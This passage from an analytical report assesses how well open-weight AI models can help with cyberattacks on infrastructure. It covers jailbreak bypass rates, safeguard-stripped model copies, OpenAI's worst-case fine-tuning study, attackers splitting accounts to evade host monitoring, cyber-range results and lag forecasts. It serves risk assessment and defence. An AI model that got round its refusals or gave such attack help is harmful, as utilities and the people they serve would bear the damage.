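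A criminal group could afford to rent the processors to run Kimi K3. Lambert roughly guesses that a hundred processors cost $10,000 a day, or $100 each. At that rate, the model would cost $1,000 to $1,200 a day to run, and even several times that would be a minor expense for a successful ransomware gang. The technical work and the payment trail may deter such a group more than the cost. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot has published some of its own software for running the model and large numbers of agents, which reduces the technical work.

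Hosting safeguards on open-weight models are close to irrelevant for a state-backed team. A state can buy the machines and run them in its own buildings, where no foreign company has even a billing record of their use.

Smaller models lower the barrier for everyone else. The table shows the memory for the weights alone.

| Model | Parameters | At half a byte each | Accelerators | At one byte each | Accelerators |
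|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 1,400 GB | 10 | not needed | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 750 billion | 375 GB | 3 | 750 GB | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2 | 320 GB | 3 |

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter and confirmed that this did not noticeably harm its performance. Compressing a model to half a byte per parameter can reduce its ability somewhat unless it was trained for that format, as Kimi K3 was. At one byte per parameter, the hardware needed to run Z.ai's best model halved between June and August 2026, while the model became much better at writing exploits. Three accelerators are still beyond most hobbyists, but a small company or a university department might own them.

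Hosted models are cheaper still for occasional use. AISI priced a 100-million-token range run at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models on other hosts, so it may have paid different amounts. At the advertised prices, about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost as much as one with Opus, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on each attempt.

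With heavy use, a group's own servers can be cheaper than paying per run. If six accelerators for GLM-5.2 cost $600 a day, the group would have to make about 13 long runs every day to break even with a price of $46 a run. Someone interested in one town would pay heavily for the privacy of their own servers. A group working through hundreds of utilities could get that privacy at a lower price, if its servers could handle that many runs.

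### What hosts can notice and investigators can demand

A host that keeps records can see, for example, that one account has spent a week on the addresses of forty water utilities. The model usually has access to only one conversation, in which a request to examine a network looks the same from an intruder as from a security consultant.

Attackers can make monitoring harder by dividing their work among several accounts or hosts. Axios mentions criminals who buy stolen keys to AI services, so the name on a suspicious account may belong to someone whose key was stolen. Monitoring also costs money and puts off customers who want privacy, and attackers need only one host that doesn't monitor.

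Some self-hosted models serve strangers without their owners' knowledge. In January 2026 Reuters reported a survey of self-hosted models exposed to the internet. An attacker who finds one gets free computing and leaves a trail that ends at the owner's machine. The owner could read the requests, but someone who exposed a model by mistake probably isn't checking its logs. Because the largest models need so much hardware, most of these machines probably run small ones, which can give an attacker only limited help.

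It is unclear how British law applies to open-weight models. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, urges the government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply before criminals use these models routinely. RUSI says most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models, so the government still has some time.

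Investigators would gain most from new powers over hosts, which may hold the prompts, answers and payment details. These powers would add little if a host had kept no records or was based in a country that ignores British requests. A company that rents out servers may have only billing and connection records, plus whatever is on the machine if police reach it before the customer wipes it. If the model runs on a private machine, there is no company to ask, and police have to find the machine itself.

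### How often open models refuse

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but they made almost no difference in AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused short tasks, mainly ones that involved working out what a program does without its source code, but it complied after a few more tries. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated network.

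CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with attacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known ways of getting round refusals. Even the most effective one did not often make the model comply, and it tended to make the answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave the model ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 steps for each and no stated criminal purpose, the model never refused.

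GLM-5.2's training therefore makes it respond more to what a request says about the user's intentions than to the work requested. This gives a waterworks little protection, because an attacker can ask for help with a login page or a controller's manual without mentioning the town's water. Most of the separate steps of an attack are also legitimate work for security staff.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is compatible with CAISI's findings if SaferAI's tasks resembled CAISI's exploit tasks more than its openly malicious requests. SaferAI reached the model through Z.ai's own service, where safeguards depend on what the company chooses to add. Z.ai could have added filters, but nothing stopped the requests at the time, though the company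 may have logged them or reviewed them later.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses direct requests much more consistently, but its refusals are easy to bypass. Five days after Moonshot published the model's weights, the research group FAR.AI released *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine. In their tests, the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, so a developer who tested only direct requests would have thought the safeguard nearly perfect. With a simple, reusable bypass, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

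None of these tests altered the model. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse because someone with the weights can remove the refusals. Many users don't have to do that themselves. In September 2025, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counted hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss that other people had stripped of safeguards and posted online. OpenAI had released the original only the month before.

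### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had expected this and tried to find out beforehand how dangerous an altered gpt-oss could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that testing a model only as released is inadequate, because determined attackers will change it. They assumed an attacker with good technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build such a model from scratch.

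The team first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities. The team then trained it to hack, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges, a set of security tools and a web browser. They held back the hardest challenges for the final test, and also tested the model on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

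After the extra training, scores on the professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that could have been chance, and stayed below those of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

Removing refusals couldn't help much, because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. Web browsing contributed useful information in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from misjudging how long commands would take, misusing tools, or abandoning a promising approach too early, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. The researchers estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would raise the success rate on the professional set to 75%. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract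 attention.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their set of training challenges was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real products, and that their supporting tools were simple. They also warned that small open-weight models might eventually reach the level at which OpenAI considers a model to add significantly to existing routes to severe harm, and they advised developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk.

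The study is now mainly of historical interest because its reassuring result depended on a model that could not sustain an attack, and Kimi K3 has since completed a 32-step one. If the hacking training was useless in 2025 because the model could not sustain an attack, the same training might achieve more with a model that can. It might also achieve less if the newer model already has most of the skills the training would teach.

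The main government tests of 2026 do not settle this, because neither CAISI nor AISI gave the models extra training. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek and Alibaba had released comparable models within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing a similar worst-case study. Because the weights of GLM-5.3 are public, an outside laboratory could repeat OpenAI's experiment on it without its developer's permission, but would need a large budget.

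### Leaving hacking material out of training

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Training a model to refuse leaves that knowledge in its weights, where a user can get at it by removing the refusals. If the model never learned how to build an exploit, removing the refusals doesn't help, and a user has to teach it. This safeguard works equally well on a private machine and on a hosted service.

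Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing hacking material from the later stages of its training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed it from both the text the model read and the practice tasks on which it learned by trial and error, but kept general programming.

The Indian Express reported that the score on Moonshot's private test fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, which means the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the difference may be only two problems. Moonshot also published scores on this test for a DeepSeek model (85.7%) and GLM-5.3 (57.1%), and all four scores match whole numbers of problems out of 21 (19, 17, 18 and 12). A test with 42 or 63 problems would also fit. If the test has 21, a gap of two could easily be chance, and the result would be weak evidence that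 the filtering did anything.

Moonshot's other results are less reassuring than the 81.0%. In a table of them published by IT之家, the filtered model scores 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and between 83% and 100% for three leading closed models. If an independent test confirms those figures, Moonshot has released an open-weight model that is considerably better at exploits than GLM-5.3 while keeping its promise not to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, which closed models set. A developer could follow the same rule with every release and stay a few months behind closed models indefinitely.

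The filtering may have had a limited effect partly because it came late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Filtering at that stage can keep a model from learning more about hacking, but it would not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Filtering from the start might have a larger effect, but the developer would have to train a new model.

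Hacking may also be especially hard to leave out of training data. Much of exploit writing depends on understanding how programs manage memory and being good at finding bugs, and a developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model as a programmer. In biology, OpenAI roughly halved several sets of text in gpt-oss's early training, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on the subject as a similar one without the reduction. Halving is mild filtering, so stricter filtering might have worked better.

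Users can restore some of the missing knowledge. A group with the skills and budget that OpenAI imagined could train the model on its own hacking material. A cheaper option is to supply documents while the model works. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in about a million tokens at once. At Monterrey, Claude learned much of what it needed about the control software from the manufacturer's manuals. Reading about a technique doesn't teach it as well as long practice does, so supplying documents would probably help more with unfamiliar industrial equipment than with difficult exploits.

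Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, as it had promised. Outsiders can now measure how well the filtered model hacks, but they can't repeat the comparison with the unfiltered version unless Moonshot gives them access to it. The FAR.AI researchers tested whether the model would agree to help, not how good its help would be, so Moonshot's own claim is still the only evidence of how large the filtering effect is.

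## How far open models trail closed ones, and what dates follow

The safeguards that remain after a model is downloaded would do little to stop a determined attacker. Such an attacker is still limited by the abilities of downloadable models, which trail those of the best closed models. In July 2026 AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months on hacking tests. Adding it to the dates of the strongest closed models gives a rough timetable for open models to match them, from August 2026 to April 2027. Open-weight models kept to the first part of that timetable in some respects, but by December none had shown that it could finish long attacks reliably.

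### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same test, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open one's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks into one score. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

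The 3.4-month lag measures a gap that open models have already closed, so it doesn't mean they will match today's best closed model in 3.4 months. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 when GLM-5.2 came out, but a closed model doesn't count towards the lag until an open model matches it, however long it has been ahead. After a large jump by closed models, the measured lag can stay short for months while open models fall further behind.

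AISI's range for the lag comes mostly from one model, GLM-5.2. On short hacking tasks, it matched the best closed models of February 2026, a lag of four months. On long simulated attacks, it matched the best of November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older, so its lag there was longer than the published range.

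AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag on hacking therefore seems to have shrunk by about a third, though the 2025 figure comes from internal tests that outsiders can't check. Barry's separate estimate of six to seven months for hacking fits the upper end of AISI's newer range.

The lag in general ability has not shrunk. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. The lag can be quite different on individual tests. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

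Small differences in score can also move the estimate by months. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 two weeks later. Two closed models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and 153.5 in November 2025. GLM-5.1 trails by eight months and Kimi K2.6 by five if each is matched to the first of those two closed models that beat it. The uncertainty ranges around the two open models' scores overlap almost completely, so most of that three-month difference could be noise. Epoch AI's four-month average is shorter than either figure, so it must depend on other pairs of models or a looser rule for what counts as a match.

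Epoch AI also put the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that gain. Measured by how much progress open developers still had to make, the gap could reasonably be put at eight months instead of four.

Closed developers are further ahead than the lag between release dates implies, because they have working models before they release them. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it in the middle of the month. OpenAI must have had a working version before that. Release dates are still the right measure for customers who can only use what is on sale.

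### Zero Energy

In April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and has nothing to do with power supply despite its name.

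Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the fullest account of the design. The network has three separate parts, for corporate, management and research use. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software runs on individual machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. AISI told it to obtain a credential that gives administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part, and gave it no hints.

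Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no path to the goal deliberately built in. Diario TI reports second-hand that the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete path. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had found their own way to the goal.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Solved 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
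| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model work this way on its earlier ranges.

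AISI attached several caveats. It had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no person or AI system was watching for intruders. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well with the test's virtual machines. The computers lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

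The most important caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. Mathur quotes AISI as saying the models unintentionally began from "a position of assumed compromise". Zero Energy therefore measured what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, and it's poor evidence of whether they can get in. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test the models from both outside and inside the network.

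The results may still understate what the models can do. AISI called them "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

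Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least about 74% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a useful check because the firm used its own tests. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but it had no success against fully hardened ones. It was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection (52% against 51%). Zero Energy could not have revealed that weakness, because nobody was monitoring for attacks.

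OpenAI rates a model Critical, its highest cybersecurity rating, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave both Astra models this rating. The Zero Energy results are closer to the second condition than the first, though the helpful starting point and the absence of defenders make them weaker evidence.

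### Working out the dates

The projection adds the lag to the date of a closed model's achievement. The table uses AISI's current estimate and, for comparison, its estimate for 2025.

| Closed model's achievement | Counted from | Lag of 4 to 7 months | Lag of 6 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview completes "The Last Ones" | April 2026 | August to November 2026 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
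| A newer Mythos Preview completes Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range | May 2026 | September to December 2026 | November 2026 to March 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra solves Zero Energy | September 2026 | January to April 2027 | March to July 2027 |

The last row starts from GPT-6 Astra's release in September because the lag is the time between release dates. Counting from AISI's announcement in December would wrongly add three months.

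The first window had passed by December 2026, so that projection can be checked. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in July, about three months after Mythos Preview and slightly earlier than projected, but in only one of ten runs. GLM-5.3, released in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing complete exploits. That four-month lag is at the short end of AISI's range.

Open-weight models did worse on reliability. GLM-5.3 was far behind the leading closed models on Irregular's multistage scenarios. Some of those closed models may have been newer than Mythos Preview, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how far GLM-5.3 was from Mythos's level. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have come closer in November, but Moonshot is the only source of its hacking scores.

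The industrial window can't be checked because AISI has published no open-weight result on Cooling Tower. An open-weight model may already be able to complete it without anyone having tested for this.

The window for Astra's abilities is the least certain. AISI's estimate of the lag is based on how open-weight models caught up with closed ones released up to February 2026. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

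Suppose closed and open models both gain ten points a year on some scale, with open models five points, or six months, behind. Closed models then gain an extra 20 points from a new training method. Open models are now 25 points behind, which would take them two and a half years to make up at their old pace. They return to a six-month lag only if their developers find the new method or one as good.

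GLM-5.3 is some evidence that open developers can make such jumps, since a month before its release no open-weight model had written a complete exploit on ExploitBench. But the jump from Mythos to Astra is separate, and by December open developers had not shown that they could make it.

A model slightly weaker than GPT-6 Astra could also fail the Zero Energy range entirely. GPT-5.6 Sol came out only two months before Astra and never solved it. At the usual lag, open-weight models would match GPT-5.6 Sol between November 2026 and February 2027. They might then look close to Astra on short tasks but still be unable to break into a hardened network.

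### What could lengthen the lag

US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. They were in force throughout the period AISI studied, so the measured lag already includes their effect, and only tighter controls or better enforcement would lengthen it. The effect so far seems modest. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computation used for GPT-5, and the model came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and distillation may explain part of the result. Chip controls could matter more if the jumps of 2026 depended on very large amounts of computation.

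Closed developers can make distillation harder by banning accounts that collect outputs in bulk or by offering their strongest models to only a few customers. Filters on hacking requests also help, but they do less to prevent the copying of general skills, such as keeping track of a long task, because ordinary programming sessions show those skills too. If GLM-5.2 stalled on "The Last Ones" because it lacked such skills, these filters would slow open developers less than expected.

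Open developers could slow themselves down by filtering their training data, although Moonshot's attempt had at most a modest effect. They can also withhold the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but its two-week delay barely changes a lag of several months. Commercial reasons may keep more models closed than safety does. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through a service, although both companies have published the weights of other models. However, the lag depends on the best model that anyone publishes, so if four of the five leading open developers stopped publishing, the fifth could keep the lag nearly as short as before.

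A government could restrict all the developers in its country at once. China drafted export controls in October 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the controls could lengthen the lag considerably if the final version covers published weights. A licence requirement might delay each release by months, or end releases of the most capable models. But Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, despite the draft. Controls would also not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

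### What could shorten it

Distillation can shorten the lag as well as keep it steady. A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs avoids much of the expensive trial and error that produced the stronger model. Each new closed model that the public can use also gives open developers better outputs to train on. Distillation alone probably can't put an open model ahead, but it could cut a six-month lag to three or four months.

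Better tools around a model can reduce the lag without any new training. In the CritBench tests on live substation devices, the open-weight model Qwen3.5, from February 2026, did worse with general tools than GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, from August 2025. That is a lag of more than six months. With purpose-built tools, the earliest closed model in the test to beat it was GPT-5.1, from November 2025, a lag of three months. The better tools therefore cut the lag by at least three months, though the test included too few closed models to estimate either lag properly.

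The lower price of running open-weight models helps in a similar way. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The gap was far larger in another pair, where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For the price of one task with Opus 4.5, an attacker could run about 44 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens. If it had given them the same amount of money, the open-weight models would have had more chances, and their lag would probably have been shorter. AISI's finding that longer runs improve results on its ranges supports this.

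Theft could remove the lag. Someone who copied the weights of a closed frontier model could run it without filters or monitoring on the day of its release, or earlier. If the thief kept the weights private, only one group would gain this ability. If the thief posted them online, the model would become open-weight in practice, and every projection based on the normal lag would give too late a date. A state-backed team is the most likely thief, and it would also have the money to run a very large model.

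Attackers can already use better tools and more computation, while new export rules and changes in training take months to have an effect. There is therefore more reason to expect the January to April 2027 window to move slightly earlier than much later, unless Chinese developers stop publishing or Astra depended on something they can't reproduce.

### Forecasts

The earliest relevant forecast, the NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* (May 2025), predicted that by 2027 AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use. By late 2026 an open-weight model could do part of this, as GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox showed. The forecast was right about known flaws, but it didn't mention models that would find their own way through a hardened network.

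AISI made a more precise forecast, that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and it was wrong, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress during 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them. AISI now sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow, The Straits Times reported. AISI's errors concerned closed models, so they are weak evidence about open ones, but they are a reason not to treat April 2027 as a cautious estimate.

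In December 2026 Haigh forecast that open-weight models would probably have hacking ability comparable to Astra's during 2027. Help Net Security quotes him as using a lag of four to six months, slightly shorter than AISI's published range. Counting from September, this lag would end between January and March, so his forecast could still be right if open developers took several months longer. It does assume that they will repeat the latest jumps, which AISI declined to assume in July.

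### Matching a score and damaging a plant

All these dates concern test scores. A model that solved Zero Energy would control a simulated research company's computers, but an attacker at a waterworks would still have to reach and operate the industrial equipment. Haigh said the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

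The lag may also be longer for industrial work, because developers have plenty of programming tasks to train models on but few industrial controllers. Booz Allen reported in October 2026 that frontier models had operated real equipment in its laboratory. If those models were already on sale, open-weight models of similar general ability would arrive by May 2027, assuming a seven-month lag. CritBench suggests that these models might still need purpose-built tools to do as well on real equipment.

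The 2027 dates are estimates of when an open-weight model might defeat a hardened network. They are too late for the weakest targets, because the open-weight models of 2026 may already be good enough to help an attacker reach controllers exposed to the internet.

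## How fast infrastructure is being secured, and whom open models help

An open-weight model may match GPT-6 Astra early in 2027. That date would matter less if utilities had removed the weaknesses that allow the easiest attacks, such as default passwords and controllers that anyone can reach from the internet. Much of this work takes only days, but American water utilities have been slow to do it. Repairing the equipment itself can easily take longer than the four to seven months that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight models also help defenders, most clearly when skilled staff need to investigate an attack quickly. They are less useful to a town that knows about a flaw but can't shut down its plant to fix it.

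### Inspections and counts of exposed equipment

In May 2024 the EPA found that over 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were breaking basic cybersecurity rules. The agency's examples, as Hammer lists them, were unchanged factory passwords, a single login shared by all staff, and former employees who still had access. A utility can correct all of these without buying anything. The percentage doesn't show how many of the country's roughly 50,000 systems an outsider could break into. Inspectors may have chosen systems they already suspected, and a shared login is much less serious than a controller open to the internet.

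The finding is also more than two years old. More recent evidence suggests the same weaknesses persist, but doesn't provide a new percentage. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026, in which the British agency found decades-old security problems across critical sectors. Many older systems in the energy sector were never meant to connect to the internet.

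Two waves of attacks give a rough idea of the pace in the United States. In November 2023 intruders reached an internet-connected controller near Aliquippa that still had its factory password. Federal agencies then published a warning about the method. In July 2026, 32 months later, attackers again reached water utilities' controllers over the internet. By 30 July the FBI had reports from 27 providers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure*. The two groups of controllers came from different manufacturers, so some utilities may have secured one kind and overlooked the other. Still, 32 months is four and a half to eight times the current lag.

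Some equipment also remained exposed after the July attacks. Securin counted 791 exposed Rockwell controllers 110 days after the FBI and EPA told utilities to take such equipment off the internet, though some of the controllers may belong to factories.

### Why industrial systems are slow to patch

An office can install a patch and restart its computers overnight, but a plant may have to stop the process that a controller runs before patching it. Hitachi, which makes industrial control systems, points out that infrastructure can't tolerate long stoppages. A large plant might switch to a spare controller during the update, but a small town may have no spare, in which case a failed update would cut off its water.

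Old equipment makes infrastructure harder to secure. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that older operational systems may be hard to patch or unable to support modern protections. If a manufacturer no longer issues updates for a controller, the utility can only isolate or replace it.

Most utilities also have few staff to do the work. About 90% of American water utilities serve fewer than 3,300 people, according to *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The person who would install a patch may also read the meters and repair the mains.

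Even a well-staffed utility can't repair the software inside a controller by itself. It has to wait for the manufacturer to write a patch, and often for a contractor to install it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws in their own software. Corman (2026), who founded a project to make water utilities more resilient, told a US House subcommittee in May that Glasswing had no industrial control vendors. The companies that would have to repair controllers were therefore missing from the main effort to find flaws before attackers did. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including some that provide power and water. Hitachi joined the same month.

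An example with invented figures shows how these delays compare with the lag. A closed model finds a flaw in a common controller, and the manufacturer takes two months to issue a patch. Every plant installs the patch during its yearly maintenance shutdown, and the shutdowns are spread evenly over the year. Four months after the discovery, two-twelfths of the plants (17%) have installed it. After seven months, five-twelfths (42%) have. If open-weight models can find the same flaw by then, most plants will still be vulnerable.

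Attackers may not even have to wait that long. GLM-5.3 built its attack on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had already published. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that attackers can use AI to study an industrial vendor's patch for clues about the flaw it repairs. In the example, they would have the patch after two months, before any plant had installed it, and would no longer need a model that could find the flaw unaided.

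The number of patches is also growing. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 were critical or high in severity. These figures don't show how many flaws have been fixed. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to prepare for patches that would address decades of neglected maintenance. As the number of patches grows, a utility with one part-time technician will find it harder to pick out the few that matter to its pumps.

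### Fixes that take days and replacements that take years

The fourth premise of the argument about open-weight models, that hardening takes longer than the lag, is much more convincing for patches and replacements than for simple fixes. Someone can change a factory-set password or close a former employee's account in minutes. In July, the FBI and EPA also told utilities to strengthen authentication, control network access and stay able to run their plants by hand (Turan, 2026, *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*). A utility could do much of this within days.

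Taking a controller off the internet can be hard because the staff may depend on the connection. Hammer notes that remote access lets two people run a plant that used to need six. Without it, someone has to drive to the pumping station at night. A virtual private network (VPN) keeps remote access but requires users to log in before they can reach the controller. A small utility may need a contractor to set one up, but that should still take only weeks.

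Simple fixes also protect against the automated attacks that criminals can already carry out with open models. On 24 November the NCSC published advice on ARTEX and similar frameworks, which direct groups of AI agents to probe systems for weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers often pair these frameworks with open models or with illegally resold access to AI services. The frameworks mostly exploit default or leaked passwords and configuration mistakes, not new flaws. The security firm Infrawatch found the frameworks running on 8,105 machines, though some may belong to legitimate testers, the users they were originally built for. The report identifies no utility as a victim, but it is more direct evidence of attackers using open models than anything investigators have published about the water attacks.

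Other work will take years, however urgent it becomes. A utility that wants to replace old controllers or separate its control network from its office network has to find the money, order equipment and schedule outages. Upgrading encryption is a different kind of work, but its official timetable gives a sense of how long large upgrades take. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, the head of the NCSC says organisations should aim to adopt stronger encryption by January 2031, about four years away. Large organisations have to find and update software throughout their networks, and transport networks are reportedly among the most exposed systems.

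*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC's December advice after the Zero Energy test, includes both quick and slow work. Help Net Security reports that Haigh told organisations to remove unnecessary internet connections, patch flaws within hours, monitor continuously and rehearse recovery. They should replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in. A waterworks could remove unnecessary internet connections this week, but it probably can't patch a controller within hours, so disconnecting or isolating the controller becomes more important. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Many organisations had evidently not followed it before. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, blames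 "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment.

### Help for utilities in late 2026

On 31 August the White House and the state of Texas launched Project Watershed 250, which offers water utilities free security services. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 participating companies, including Microsoft, Google, Dragos and Forescout. The launch came a month after the summer's attacks, but the White House had been planning the programme for months.

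The pilot lasts six months, so it should end around the end of February 2027, within the period when an open-weight model might match Astra. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said its lessons would guide a possible expansion to other states, so most of the country may have to wait until spring for similar help. The official announcement didn't include the number of participating utilities, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*. That will make it hard to judge whether the pilot has succeeded. CISA, one of the federal partners, also has fewer resources because the government cut them over the year before Mythos, as Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported.

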